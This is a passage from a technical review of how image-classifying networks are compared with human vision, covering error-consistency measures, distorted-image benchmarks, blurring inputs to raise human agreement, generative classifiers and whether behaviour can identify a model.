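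### Why chance-level pictures should be left out

The extreme regime consists of the 11 distorted conditions, out of 65, in which people were not reliably more accurate than guessing. Most answers there are guesses, so people no longer fail on the same pictures or choose the same wrong labels. A network then has no human pattern to match, and its low agreement with people is not evidence of how it works. Xu and colleagues also divide each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people, and a divisor close to zero would turn small random errors into large differences between models.

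They warn that including such pictures may have made earlier conclusions less reliable. Model-vs-human already applies a stricter rule, leaving out conditions in which people are right less than 20% of the time. For example, it excludes photographs at 3% contrast, even though people still beat chance on them.

### Measuring agreement on wrong labels

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures that compare the wrong labels, which kappa ignores. They liken classifiers to students taking a multiple-choice exam. Students who pick the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous.

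Suppose a person and two models label the 160 pictures from the earlier example. Both models get the same pictures wrong, so each has a kappa of 0.21 with the person. The person also gets 16 of those pictures wrong, calling the 8 cats dogs and the 8 dogs cats.

| Answers on the 16 shared mistakes | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pictures of cats | 8 dog | 6 dog, 2 bear | 1 dog, 7 chair |
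| 8 pictures of dogs | 8 cat | 6 cat, 2 bear | 1 cat, 7 chair |
| Same wrong label as the person | – | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Agreement expected by chance | – | 0.375 | 0.0625 |
| Misclassification agreement | – | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Misclassification agreement uses the same formula as kappa, but applies it only to the labels that two classifiers gave to pictures they both got wrong. The observed agreement is the share of these pictures on which the wrong labels match. To get the expected agreement, researchers multiply the two classifiers' shares of each label and add the products. For model A, this is 0.5 × 0.375 for "dog" plus 0.5 × 0.375 for "cat", or 0.375. The observed agreement is 0.75, so the misclassification agreement is (0.75 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375), or 0.60.

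Two classifiers can get a high value without responding to the same misleading detail in a picture. Model A would score about 0.60 even if the three quarters of its misclassified cats that it labels as dogs were picked at random, because the formula doesn't correct for general tendencies such as confusing cats with dogs. Such tendencies may be human-like, but they are weaker evidence of shared features than agreement about which particular cats look like dogs.

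The measure also needs enough shared mistakes. If two classifiers are each right on 95% of 160 pictures and their errors are independent, they share fewer than one mistake on average. The 2025 study warns that misclassification agreement can mislead when accuracy is high, and that kappa can mislead when accuracy is low.

Class-level error divergence compares the habits directly and doesn't require both classifiers to see the same pictures. For each true category, it takes the distribution of a classifier's wrong answers, *P*, and compares it with the other classifier's distribution, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

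JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The final figure averages the divergence over categories, weighting each category by the number of mistakes the two classifiers made in it. If the proportions in the table held for all mistakes, the divergence from the person would be 0.14 for model A and 0.72 for model B.

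The researchers add half a mistake to the count for each possible answer so that categories with few mistakes don't produce extreme results. This also makes two classifiers that rarely err look alike, because both error distributions are then nearly flat. That matters for the 2026 study's finding that people's error patterns depend much more on how hard a distortion is than on its type. The clearest evidence for this was that conditions in the near regime resembled one another, but the researchers acknowledge that scarce errors may explain some of the resemblance.

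In human data, people can agree on which pictures they get wrong without agreeing on the wrong label. At 5% contrast, people agreed unusually well on which pictures they could recognise but chose different wrong labels for the rest. Mild noise and mild blur produced similar kappas between people, but noise led them to the same wrong label much more often. As pictures got harder, agreement on wrong labels generally fell faster than agreement on which pictures were misclassified. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild damage often makes an object look like one particular other thing, which misleads everyone in the same way.

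The 2025 study also tested whether networks that make similar mistakes have similar representations. Among pairs tested on the same dataset, they generally did, and the correlations were strong. This supports inferring similar representations from similar decisions, which earlier theory left open, but only when comparing networks with each other. Most of the image networks had also learned from the same photographs. Nobody has shown that the relation holds between a network and a person.

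### Rankings that change with difficulty

To rank the models, Xu and colleagues chose one condition per distortion from the near regime and one from the far regime. They averaged each model's kappa and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the corresponding average between people. A score of 1 means the model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

The models fell into three groups: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text.

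| Regime | Order of the groups |
|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and convolutional networks ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers about level, both ahead of convolutional networks |

(The study's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, results and discussion match the table.) No model scored close to 1 in either regime.

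The researchers offer two explanations for the convolutional networks' good scores in the near regime. Mild damage leaves both shape and texture partly intact, so a network that relies on texture can reach the same answers as a person who relies on shape. Alternatively, people may also use texture when a picture is slightly damaged. Severe damage often destroys the fine texture, and convolutional networks then stop making errors like those people make. Transformers depend less on texture, which may be why their errors remain more human-like.

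We cannot tell from the rankings which of these explanations is correct, and the difference matters for interpretability. If the first is correct, a network could score well in the near regime while relying on different features from people. The second would mean that the shared answers reflect shared features.

Accuracy may also contribute to the reversal. The scale matches conditions by how hard they are for people, but the models' accuracies still differ, and a gap between a model's accuracy and people's limits kappa. If people are right on 80% of mildly damaged pictures and a transformer on 95%, their kappa cannot exceed 0.35. If people are right on half of the badly damaged pictures and a convolutional network on 15%, it cannot exceed 0.30. In both cases, models whose accuracy is closer to people's can reach a higher kappa. Accuracy can't explain the whole reversal, because convolutional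 networks also had very low misclassification agreement in the far regime, and a gap in accuracy doesn't limit that measure.

The groups also differ in more than architecture. All the convolutional networks were trained on ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models were trained on far more data, so their advantage may not come from language. The transformer group includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. The significance tests treat each model as independent evidence, but the 13 convolutional networks include four versions each of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. The study found that closely related models agree with people in similar ways.

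### LAION-C: pictures that are new to the models

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) chose difficult pictures for a different purpose, to test whether models can handle distortions they have never seen. Blur and noise no longer work for this test because LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, contains many blurred and noisy photographs. A model trained on LAION may do well on such pictures only because they are familiar.

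They therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from other pictures. They gave each distortion five strengths and set the strongest so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance, so the scale is not matched to human difficulty. Nineteen people labelled 11,400 pictures in a laboratory, choosing among 16 categories after seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table compares their accuracy with that of a ResNet-50 and EVA-G, a large vision transformer that did best of the 58 models.

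| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Patches on top | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
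| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best results of different people. EVA-G's lead comes from the three distortions that cover the object or change its brightness. Li and colleagues suspect that, on the patches, models use scraps of background that remain visible.

Error consistency between the models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 (the main text gives 0 to 0.4). Older models had similar values on model-vs-human, so Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That comparison is shaky because the older values were calculated separately for each strength of distortion, whereas Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of all the human answers, which can raise error consistency by mixing easy and hard pictures. Only one person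 saw each picture, so there is also no measure of error consistency between people to show how high a model could have scored.

Pictures that people recognise only at chance level may still contain information that a network can learn to use. Xu and colleagues describe these pictures as lacking enough information for recognition, which is the reason for excluding them. But when Li and colleagues trained a large transformer on LAION-C's six distortions, its accuracy on the pictures with patches rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, far above the best person's. Excluding chance-level pictures is right for comparing a network's mistakes with people's, but not for finding out what the network can do.

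### Agreeing with people's usual answer

A model that outperforms people can also be compared with their most common answer to each picture, whether or not that answer is right. *More Accurate, Less Human*, from August 2026, does this for 80 of the silhouettes in model-vs-human, with answers from ten people. On most pictures, the usual answer is correct, so a model that gives it gains both in accuracy and in agreement with people. The two scores differ only on pictures where the usual answer is wrong:

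accuracy − agreement = (*R* − *E*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of pictures, *R* is how often the model is right when the usual human answer is wrong, and *E* is how often it makes the usual human mistake.

SigLIP, a vision-language model, labelled 67 of the 80 silhouettes correctly and gave people's usual answer on 60, so *R* was 7 higher than *E*. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 62 correctly and gave the usual answer on 65. On the silhouettes that people usually got wrong, it therefore gave their usual wrong answer more often than the correct one. Its kappa with people was also higher, at 0.589 compared with SigLIP's 0.365.

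Of the 45 models in the study, 34 were more accurate than people, who were right 71.9% of the time. Only four of those 34 reached the average kappa between two people, 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5. This doesn't contradict the gap that Xu and colleagues found, because they tested older, openly available models and did not use the silhouettes. The kappas are imprecise because the study used only 80 pictures, and GPT-5.4-Pro's kappa of 0.493 is barely above the threshold. All four are commercial models whose internal units outside researchers can't inspect, so only the companies can check whether the models' human-like mistakes come with understandable units.

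High agreement with people on silhouettes is also a weak predictor of agreement on other tasks. The study scored the same models on three other tasks: picking the odd one out of three colours, picking the odd one out of three objects, and counting the groups of coloured points in a chart. Rank correlations between the models' scores on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the most human-like mistakes on silhouettes, matched people's choice of the odd object only 40% of the time, barely more than the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position.

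## Blurring the input: a higher score from an unchanged network

Two networks usually differ in design, training data and objective, which makes it hard to say why one of them decides more like people. In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping one network fixed and changing only its input pictures. They were testing a 2023 claim that models trained to generate pictures make more human-like decisions than ordinary classifiers.

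### Classifying by generating

An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning it learns how probable each category is, given a picture. A generative model learns how probable a picture is, often given a description. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models into classifiers and tested them on model-vs-human.

Two of the three, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify a picture of a dog with the texture of a clock, the researchers added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it using the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then "A bad photo of a clock", and so on for every category. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and chose the category whose reconstructions were closest to the original. The third model, Parti, builds a picture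 piece by piece and directly gives the picture's probability under each prompt. If all categories are equally common, Bayes' rule implies that the most likely category is the one whose prompt gives the picture the highest probability.

| Model | Type | Input width in pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generative | 64 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Parti | Generative | 256 | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
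| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 512 | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | Not generative | 224 | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Imagen's kappa was the highest yet reported on the benchmark, and its shape bias was slightly above the human average of 96%. Jaini and colleagues concluded that generative classifiers were among the leading models of how people recognise objects. Theorists have long disputed whether recognition in the brain runs mostly in one direction, from the eye to a category, or whether the brain uses an internal model of the world to infer what caused the light on the retina. Imagen's success seemed to support the second view.

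Jaini and colleagues also looked for the cause of Imagen's high shape bias. Imagen did as well as people on blurred pictures but badly on pictures that contained only fine detail. Diffusion training hides fine detail under noise, so they trained and tested a ResNet-50 with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its kappa fell from 0.21 to 0.18. When they used noise only in training, its shape bias was 57% and its kappa was 0.24, well below Imagen's 0.31. They listed the different input sizes among the limitations of their comparison. Wolff and colleagues suspected that Imagen's small input was the real reason for its scores.

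### What shrinking and blurring remove

A 64 by 64 picture has about a twelfth as many pixels as the 224 by 224 picture that most networks on the benchmark receive. Vision scientists describe the lost detail by treating a picture as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes. Wide stripes have a low spatial frequency and carry coarse structure, such as the outline of a cat, while narrow stripes have a high spatial frequency and carry fine detail, such as the wrinkles in elephant skin. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens or removes the high ones.

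Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A wave that repeats every *P* pixels keeps this share of its contrast:

exp(−2π²σ² / *P*²)

A blur with σ of 2.5 pixels keeps 89% of the contrast in a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, 62% at 16 pixels, 15% at 8, and less than 0.1% at 4. Shrinking the picture has a similar effect. A picture 64 pixels wide can show at most 32 pairs of light and dark stripes, so shrinking a 224-pixel picture to that width removes waves that repeat more often than every 7 pixels.

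### The same network with less detail

Wolff and colleagues tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained in the same way as CLIP. They left its weights unchanged but filtered each test picture first. In one version they blurred the picture, and in another they shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. The human answers came from the existing benchmark, where people saw the pictures without this extra filtering.

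| System | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unfiltered | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred with σ = 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring reduced the gap between the network's kappa and the human value from 0.15 to 0.06, half the gap that Imagen left. Shape bias rose steadily as the blur got stronger, but kappa peaked at about σ = 2.5 and then fell. A filter that kept fine detail and removed coarse structure gave low accuracy and low kappa.

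Blur also raised shape bias and kappa for almost all the other models tested, including ResNets and other vision transformers. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with σ at 3.0, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained with noise.

Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, exactly the human average, and a closer match in accuracy raises the highest possible kappa. But if we treat the whole benchmark as one set of pictures, as an approximation, that maximum was already 0.84 before the blur, far above the actual 0.28. By the same approximation, most of the right answers that the network lost were on pictures that a typical person also got wrong. Its accuracy fell from about 59% to 45% on those pictures, but only from about 85% to 82% on pictures that the person got right.

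### How much of Imagen's score this explains

Wolff and colleagues conclude that Imagen's small input, rather than its generative objective, explains its human-like behaviour. The 2023 results for kappa support this conclusion. Stable Diffusion and Parti are also generative but received larger pictures, and neither had a higher kappa than CLIP.

The explanation works less well for shape bias. Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases of 93% and 92% with inputs at least as wide as CLIP's, so shrinking cannot be the reason. Diffusion noise might explain Stable Diffusion's shape bias, but Parti is not a diffusion model. Wolff and colleagues also did not test Imagen with larger pictures. Their experiment shows that a network can exceed Imagen's kappa without a generative objective, but the objective may still have contributed to Imagen's scores.

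A more direct test suggests that the training objective does have some effect. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven versions of one network that differed only in the balance between generative and discriminative training. Versions that mixed the two had a higher kappa with people than the purely discriminative version, and the best had a shape bias close to 0.7. The purely generative version also had a lower kappa, which is unsurprising because it had never learned to classify. None of the eleven matched Imagen's kappa.

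Generative training may work partly by making fine detail less important. Chang Ortega and colleagues altered cue-conflict pictures step by step so that a trained network assigned them a higher probability. The fine texture faded and the overall shape remained when the network had enough generative training, and its shape bias rose without retraining. The procedure had almost no effect with the purely discriminative network.

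### A filter fitted to human mistakes

Wolff and colleagues next searched for the best filter. They calculated which pictures a model should get right and which it should get wrong to agree with people as much as possible. They then used an optimisation procedure to adjust the filter so that the frozen network would be right and wrong on the same pictures. The

 procedure adjusted 12,544 numbers, each of which controlled how strongly the filter passed waves of a particular frequency and direction. The result was mainly a low-pass filter, and pictures passed through it looked the same as blurred ones. It gave a kappa of 0.38.

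The benchmark has fewer than 12,000 pictures, and the filter had more adjustable numbers than that. Wolff and colleagues fitted it to all the pictures and kept none for testing, so the 0.38 probably overstates how well the filter would do on new pictures. To limit overfitting, they smoothed the filter and penalised large values. But the penalty pushes a frequency towards zero even if removing it doesn't improve kappa, so the penalty itself may have removed some of the fine detail. The blur experiments are better evidence that removing fine detail helps, because blur has only one adjustable number and its kappa was just 0.01 lower.

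### The detail available to people in a brief glimpse

People also lose some of the detail in a picture. The optics of the eye blur the image, and the retina and the next stages of processing weaken some spatial frequencies more than others. Researchers measure the overall loss by showing people faint stripes and finding the lowest contrast they can detect. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of that threshold, so a person who needs a contrast of 1% has a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function gives this value for each spatial frequency.

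The shape of the contrast sensitivity function depends on how long people look. With plenty of time, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When stripes appear only briefly or flicker rapidly, the peak moves towards wider stripes, and the visual system behaves more like a low-pass filter. Wolff and colleagues used D. H. Kelly's 1979 model to calculate the function for the benchmark's 200-millisecond flash. The Gaussian filter that fitted it best had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same value that gave the highest kappa.

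They also used the calculated function as the filter, which gave a kappa of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur's. This is stronger evidence for a link with human vision than the learned filter provides, because the function came from measurements with striped patterns and was not adjusted to the benchmark.

Kelly's measurements are unusual, however, because he used eye tracking to keep the image still on the retina. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined contrast data from 18 studies but left out Kelly's because they differed too much from comparable measurements made without stabilisation. The stabilisation probably matters less for a flash of 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for eye movements. Detecting a faint pattern is also a different task from recognising a clearly visible object.

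In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to images at one narrow range of frequencies at a time and measured how much it took to reduce object-recognition accuracy to 50%. An observer relies most on the frequencies where a little noise does the most harm. For 14 people, these frequencies covered one octave, so the highest was twice the lowest. For 76 networks, the range was between 2.3 and 6 octaves. Noise at both higher and lower frequencies than the people relied on impaired the networks, but blur addresses only the higher ones.

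Subramanian and colleagues also report that people are typically most sensitive to noise at 28 to 56 waves per picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, those waves repeat every 4 to 8 pixels, and the best blur removes most of their contrast. Viewing time may explain the conflict, because participants in this study could look for as long as they liked. The method may also matter, since adding noise at a frequency and removing that frequency give different results in people.

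### The best attainable scores

Perfect accuracy forces kappa to 0, so the benchmark's rewards for accuracy and for human-like mistakes conflict. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest possible kappa at each level of accuracy. They call the resulting curve the Pareto frontier, meaning that no point on it can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

For one set of pictures, kappa can be written as

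κ = 2(*r* − *pq*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

where *p* is the model's accuracy, *q* is a person's accuracy and *r* is the share of pictures that both get right. If *p* and *q* are fixed, only *r* can change. The model should therefore use its right answers on the pictures that people also got right. If everyone is equally accurate, this means being right on the pictures that the most people recognised. Wolff and colleagues found the best choice of pictures for every possible accuracy and then combined the results across the benchmark.

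The highest possible average kappa was 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. This is well above the 0.43 between people, because a model can match what people have in common without matching their individual mistakes. Suppose three people label ten pictures. All three mislabel picture 1, and each also mislabels one picture that the other two get right. Any two people have a kappa of 0.38, but a model that mislabels only picture 1 has a kappa of 0.62 with each of them.

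Wolff and colleagues say the frontier has no uncertainty because they calculated it from fixed data. But those data include chance mistakes, which a real network can't predict, so 0.674 is an upper limit on the score rather than a realistic goal.

Many of the networks reached their highest kappa when blur had reduced their accuracy to about the human level. Wolff, Rusak and Brendel had earlier suggested in *Removing High Frequency Information Improves DNN Behavioral Alignment* that engineers may have to choose between superhuman accuracy and human-like behaviour. The frontier shows that a network cannot have both at the extreme, but the blurred network is still far below it, so a network with the same accuracy could agree with people much more.

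### What a higher score reveals about the mechanism

If the filter reproduces an early stage of human vision, the filter and the network together are more human-like than the network alone. The match with contrast sensitivity supports this, although it concerns only the first step. A stronger test would be to show people the pictures for longer and check whether the best filter changes as their contrast sensitivity does. Wolff and colleagues did not try this, because people would make fewer mistakes, a larger share of them random, and would have time to move their eyes.

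The rest of the network is no more human-like than before, because each unit still computes the same function of its input. The filter can change which features the network uses for a picture, but it can't add new ones. For example, a blurred picture contains less fur texture to activate a unit that responds to fur, so units that respond to outlines may have more influence on the decision.

The increase in kappa from 0.28 to 0.37 is larger than the 0.07 difference between CLIP and a standard ResNet-50 in the 2021 benchmark. A difference of that size between two networks is therefore not enough to show that one has learned more human-like features. The wording of the labels can also change a score. In the 2023 study, CLIP's shape bias was 57% with 80 prompts per category and 80% with a single prompt, although its weights were the same.

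A low kappa is also weaker evidence than it seems that a network and people use different strategies. For OpenCLIP, more than half of the gap disappeared when blurring removed fine detail from the images. If people could not use that detail in 200 milliseconds either, much of the gap came from the network having more information than people did, not from how it processed that information.

Training on blurred pictures, which changes the network's weights, has had smaller effects on these scores than blurring the input. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained networks on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. Wolff and colleagues report that these networks had kappas well below 0.2, only slightly higher than those of standard networks. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*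 found that such training made networks much better at recognising blurred pictures but hardly improved their recognition of overall shape. One likely reason for the small effect on kappa is that a network trained on blur learns to cope with it, and then no longer fails on the pictures that a brief glimpse makes hard for people.

Other changes to the training pictures can have a larger effect. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on pictures that imitated how children's vision develops. Gradually improving sharpness raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, whereas gradually improving contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73. These networks may have learned different features, but a higher shape bias isn't enough to show it, because blurring the test pictures raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 without changing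 the network.

The blurred network also shows that a higher kappa need not come with more interpretable units. Blurring the input raises kappa from 0.28 to 0.37 but leaves the units unchanged, so experimenters who tested them with ordinary photographs would get the same interpretability scores either way. The scores could differ only if the experimenters treated the filter as part of the network and chose their example images accordingly.

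## Can behaviour identify the model that produced it?

Blurring the input raised a network's kappa without changing the network, so a score alone is weak evidence about what is inside. Behaviour may not even be enough to tell one network from another. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this with simulations in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They used a known network to generate the "human" responses, compared twenty candidate networks with those responses by a standard method, and counted how often the method picked the right one.

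### Choosing the odd one out

The simulations copy the THINGS odd-one-out experiment. In each trial, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. The researchers collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 photographs.

A network can do this task without special training. The similarity *S* of two pictures is the sum, over all units, of one picture's activation times the other's. The two most similar pictures belong together, which leaves the third as the odd one out. People don't always give the same answer, so the model turns similarities into probabilities. For pictures *a*, *b* and *c*:

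P(*a* is odd) = exp(*S*(*b*, *c*)/*T*) / [exp(*S*(*b*, *c*)/*T*) + exp(*S*(*a*, *c*)/*T*) + exp(*S*(*a*, *b*)/*T*)]

The temperature *T* sets how random the choices are. Suppose a network has one unit for animals and one for grass. A dog on a lawn gives (1, 1), a cat on a sofa (1, 0) and a car on a lawn (0, 1). The dog is then as similar to the car as to the cat, but most people would pick the car as the odd one out. Doubling the animal unit's activations makes the dog more similar to the cat than to the car, which matches their choice.

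| Odd one out | Similarity of the other two | Probability | Similarity after doubling | Probability, *T* = 1 | Probability, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a lawn | 1 | 42% | 4 | 94% | 74% |
| Cat on a sofa | 1 | 42% | 1 | 5% | 16% |
| Dog on a lawn | 0 | 16% | 0 | 2% | 10% |

(The percentages are rounded, and the first column of them uses *T* = 1.)

Researchers often reweight a network's features before comparing it with people. This is reasonable because a network might have the right features in the wrong proportions. The most flexible version also mixes features by multiplying the activations by a square matrix. For a network with 1,024 units in its last layer, that matrix has about a million adjustable numbers.

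### Recovering a known source

Avitan and Golan fitted a full matrix to 4.5 million human answers for each of twenty networks that differed in architecture and training. They then adjusted the temperature, *T*, to make each network's answers as variable as people's. When about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, the majority choice of the others predicted a person's answer 67.8% of the time, so Avitan and Golan set *T* to give the same figure.

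In each simulation, one of these fitted networks was the source, and it generated answers to new triplets by sampling from its probabilities. Each of the twenty candidates, including the source's original network, then learned a matrix from these answers, starting from its unfitted features. The winner was the candidate that best predicted answers about pictures not used in fitting. If the method works, the winner should be the source's original network.

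The researchers ran 600 simulations at each of 18 sample sizes, 30 for every source. Picking a candidate at random would be right 5% of the time. The method found the source in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million. When the researchers added ten more networks, recovery levelled off at about 70%.

The errors also affected broad conclusions. In the larger set, the winner had the same type of training objective as the source in only 73.7% of simulations, even though there were just three types. It had the same type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3%. A researcher who concluded from such a comparison that people see more like a transformer than a convolutional network could easily be wrong.

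The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 repeatedly ranked first on answers that another network had produced. Removing CLIP would not have solved the problem, because four of the twenty networks ranked below second place, on average, on their own data.

### Why the wrong network wins

The number of adjustable weights does not seem to explain the difficulty of recovering the source network. A network with more units gets a larger matrix, but recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every network to 500 features. They then used a regression to find which properties of the source and competing networks were associated with a smaller lead for the source.

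One was how much fitting had changed a network's geometry, the distances between its representations of all the pictures. Before fitting, the networks' geometries differed widely, with correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.5. Fitting to human answers moved them all towards a similar arrangement, which removed much of what distinguished them. The change, measured as 1 minus the correlation between a network's distances before and after fitting, was 0.17 for the CLIP model and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, a convolutional network.

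Sources that had changed a lot were harder to recover, probably because the fitting procedure penalises departures from the original features. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the procedure has to reproduce a large change using only noisy simulated answers, while CLIP starts close to the target.

The other property was the source's effective dimensionality after fitting, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its representations vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, it equals

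(sum of the λ's)² / (sum of the squared λ's)

By this measure, two directions with variances of 1 and 1 have a dimensionality of 2, and two with variances of 9 and 1 have a dimensionality of 1.2. After fitting, dimensionality was 16 for CLIP and 218 for EfficientNet-B7. Source models with high dimensionality were harder to recover, perhaps because the same number of answers has to determine more directions. This finding is less secure than the one about geometry, because the effect of dimensionality was no longer significant when it was measured differently, while the effect of changed geometry remained.

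### Better fit, worse identification

If researchers stopped reweighting, the networks would predict people's choices much less accurately. The table shows how often three of the networks, and all twenty on average, predicted real human choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

| Weights fitted to people | CLIP, ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 53.7% | 36.9% | 43.2% |
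| One per unit | 55.8% | 55.6% | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Matrix with 30 columns | 59.4% | 59.4% | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| Full square matrix | 59.6% | 59.3% | 50.7% | 55.5% |

The vision transformer ViT-L/16 leads CLIP by six percentage points without fitting, but the two are level with a full matrix. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with different amounts of flexibility and found that more flexible fitting improved prediction but made the source model harder to identify. Part of this flexibility seems unnecessary, since 30 columns predict people as well as the full matrix does in the table. For a network with 1,024 units, 30 columns contain about 31,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about a million in the full matrix.

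Model-vs-human compares a network's own decisions with people's, without fitting any weights to human responses, so the recovery rates from the odd-one-out task don't apply to it. If one of the benchmark's networks had supplied the "human" answers, the others would not have been fitted to those answers, and the source network should score highest given enough pictures. The risk of identifying the wrong network returns when researchers tune something to raise the score, such as the filter that Wolff and colleagues fitted to human mistakes.

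A model that wins without being fitted still doesn't identify the mechanism behind human answers. The simulations always included the true source among the candidates, but a real comparison doesn't include the human visual system, so the winner is only the closest of the networks tested. Avitan and Golan therefore call successful recovery necessary but not sufficient.

A benchmark can fail to separate its models even without fitted weights. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. For most brain regions, several very different models were effectively tied with the best one. Ties also occurred when the researchers compared geometries directly, so reweighting alone does not explain them. They counted a model as tied if its average score fell within the best model's confidence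 interval, which is a lenient rule when the same ten people provide every score.

One way to break ties between models is to compare how similar each brain region is to all the others, since models with equal scores for one region could have very different patterns of similarity. The pattern in the brain was very stable from person to person, but many top-ranked models did not reproduce it.

### Images designed to make models disagree

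Accurate networks agree on most ordinary photographs, so another way to separate models is to change the pictures. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example of how such agreement can hide what a network relies on. Owners photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could learn to distinguish pets from wild animals with high accuracy by using traces of the camera.

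They therefore generated images on which two models confidently disagree. To find an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B as a 3, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise this score:

controversiality = min{*p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7)}

If model A gives an image probabilities of 0.95 for a 7 and 0.02 for a 3, and model B gives it 0.10 and 0.90, the score is 0.90. This is the smallest of 0.95, 0.98 (1 − 0.02), 0.90 and 0.90 (1 − 0.10). The researchers required a score of at least 0.75. Whatever a person sees in such an image, at least one of the models must be wrong about it.

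In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 of these images, made from all pairs of nine models of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit was to be present, and they could rate every digit zero. They needed that option because images made from two standard discriminative networks usually looked meaningless to them, although both networks confidently detected digits in them. One of these networks did so even though its training had included pictures without digits.

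A generative classifier's ratings correlated best with people's. The second experiment tested seven models and 60 people on small colour photographs from ten categories. JEM-20, a network trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how probable they are, did best. In both experiments, other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also include generative inference, which Imagen's scores later seemed to support. Their own results only partly support this. Controversial images made up almost nine tenths of each test, so they largely determined the overall winner. On ordinary digits, the discriminative networks predicted people's judgements better than the generative winner did. On the controversial colour images alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than purely discriminative networks with adversarial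 training.

The method is better at exposing failures than at identifying the best model. Two networks can agree on nearly every ordinary digit and still respond to noise in ways that no person would, which a benchmark of ordinary digits would not reveal.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Two physically different stimuli are metamers if they look identical to an observer, as when two mixtures of light appear the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks instead of people.

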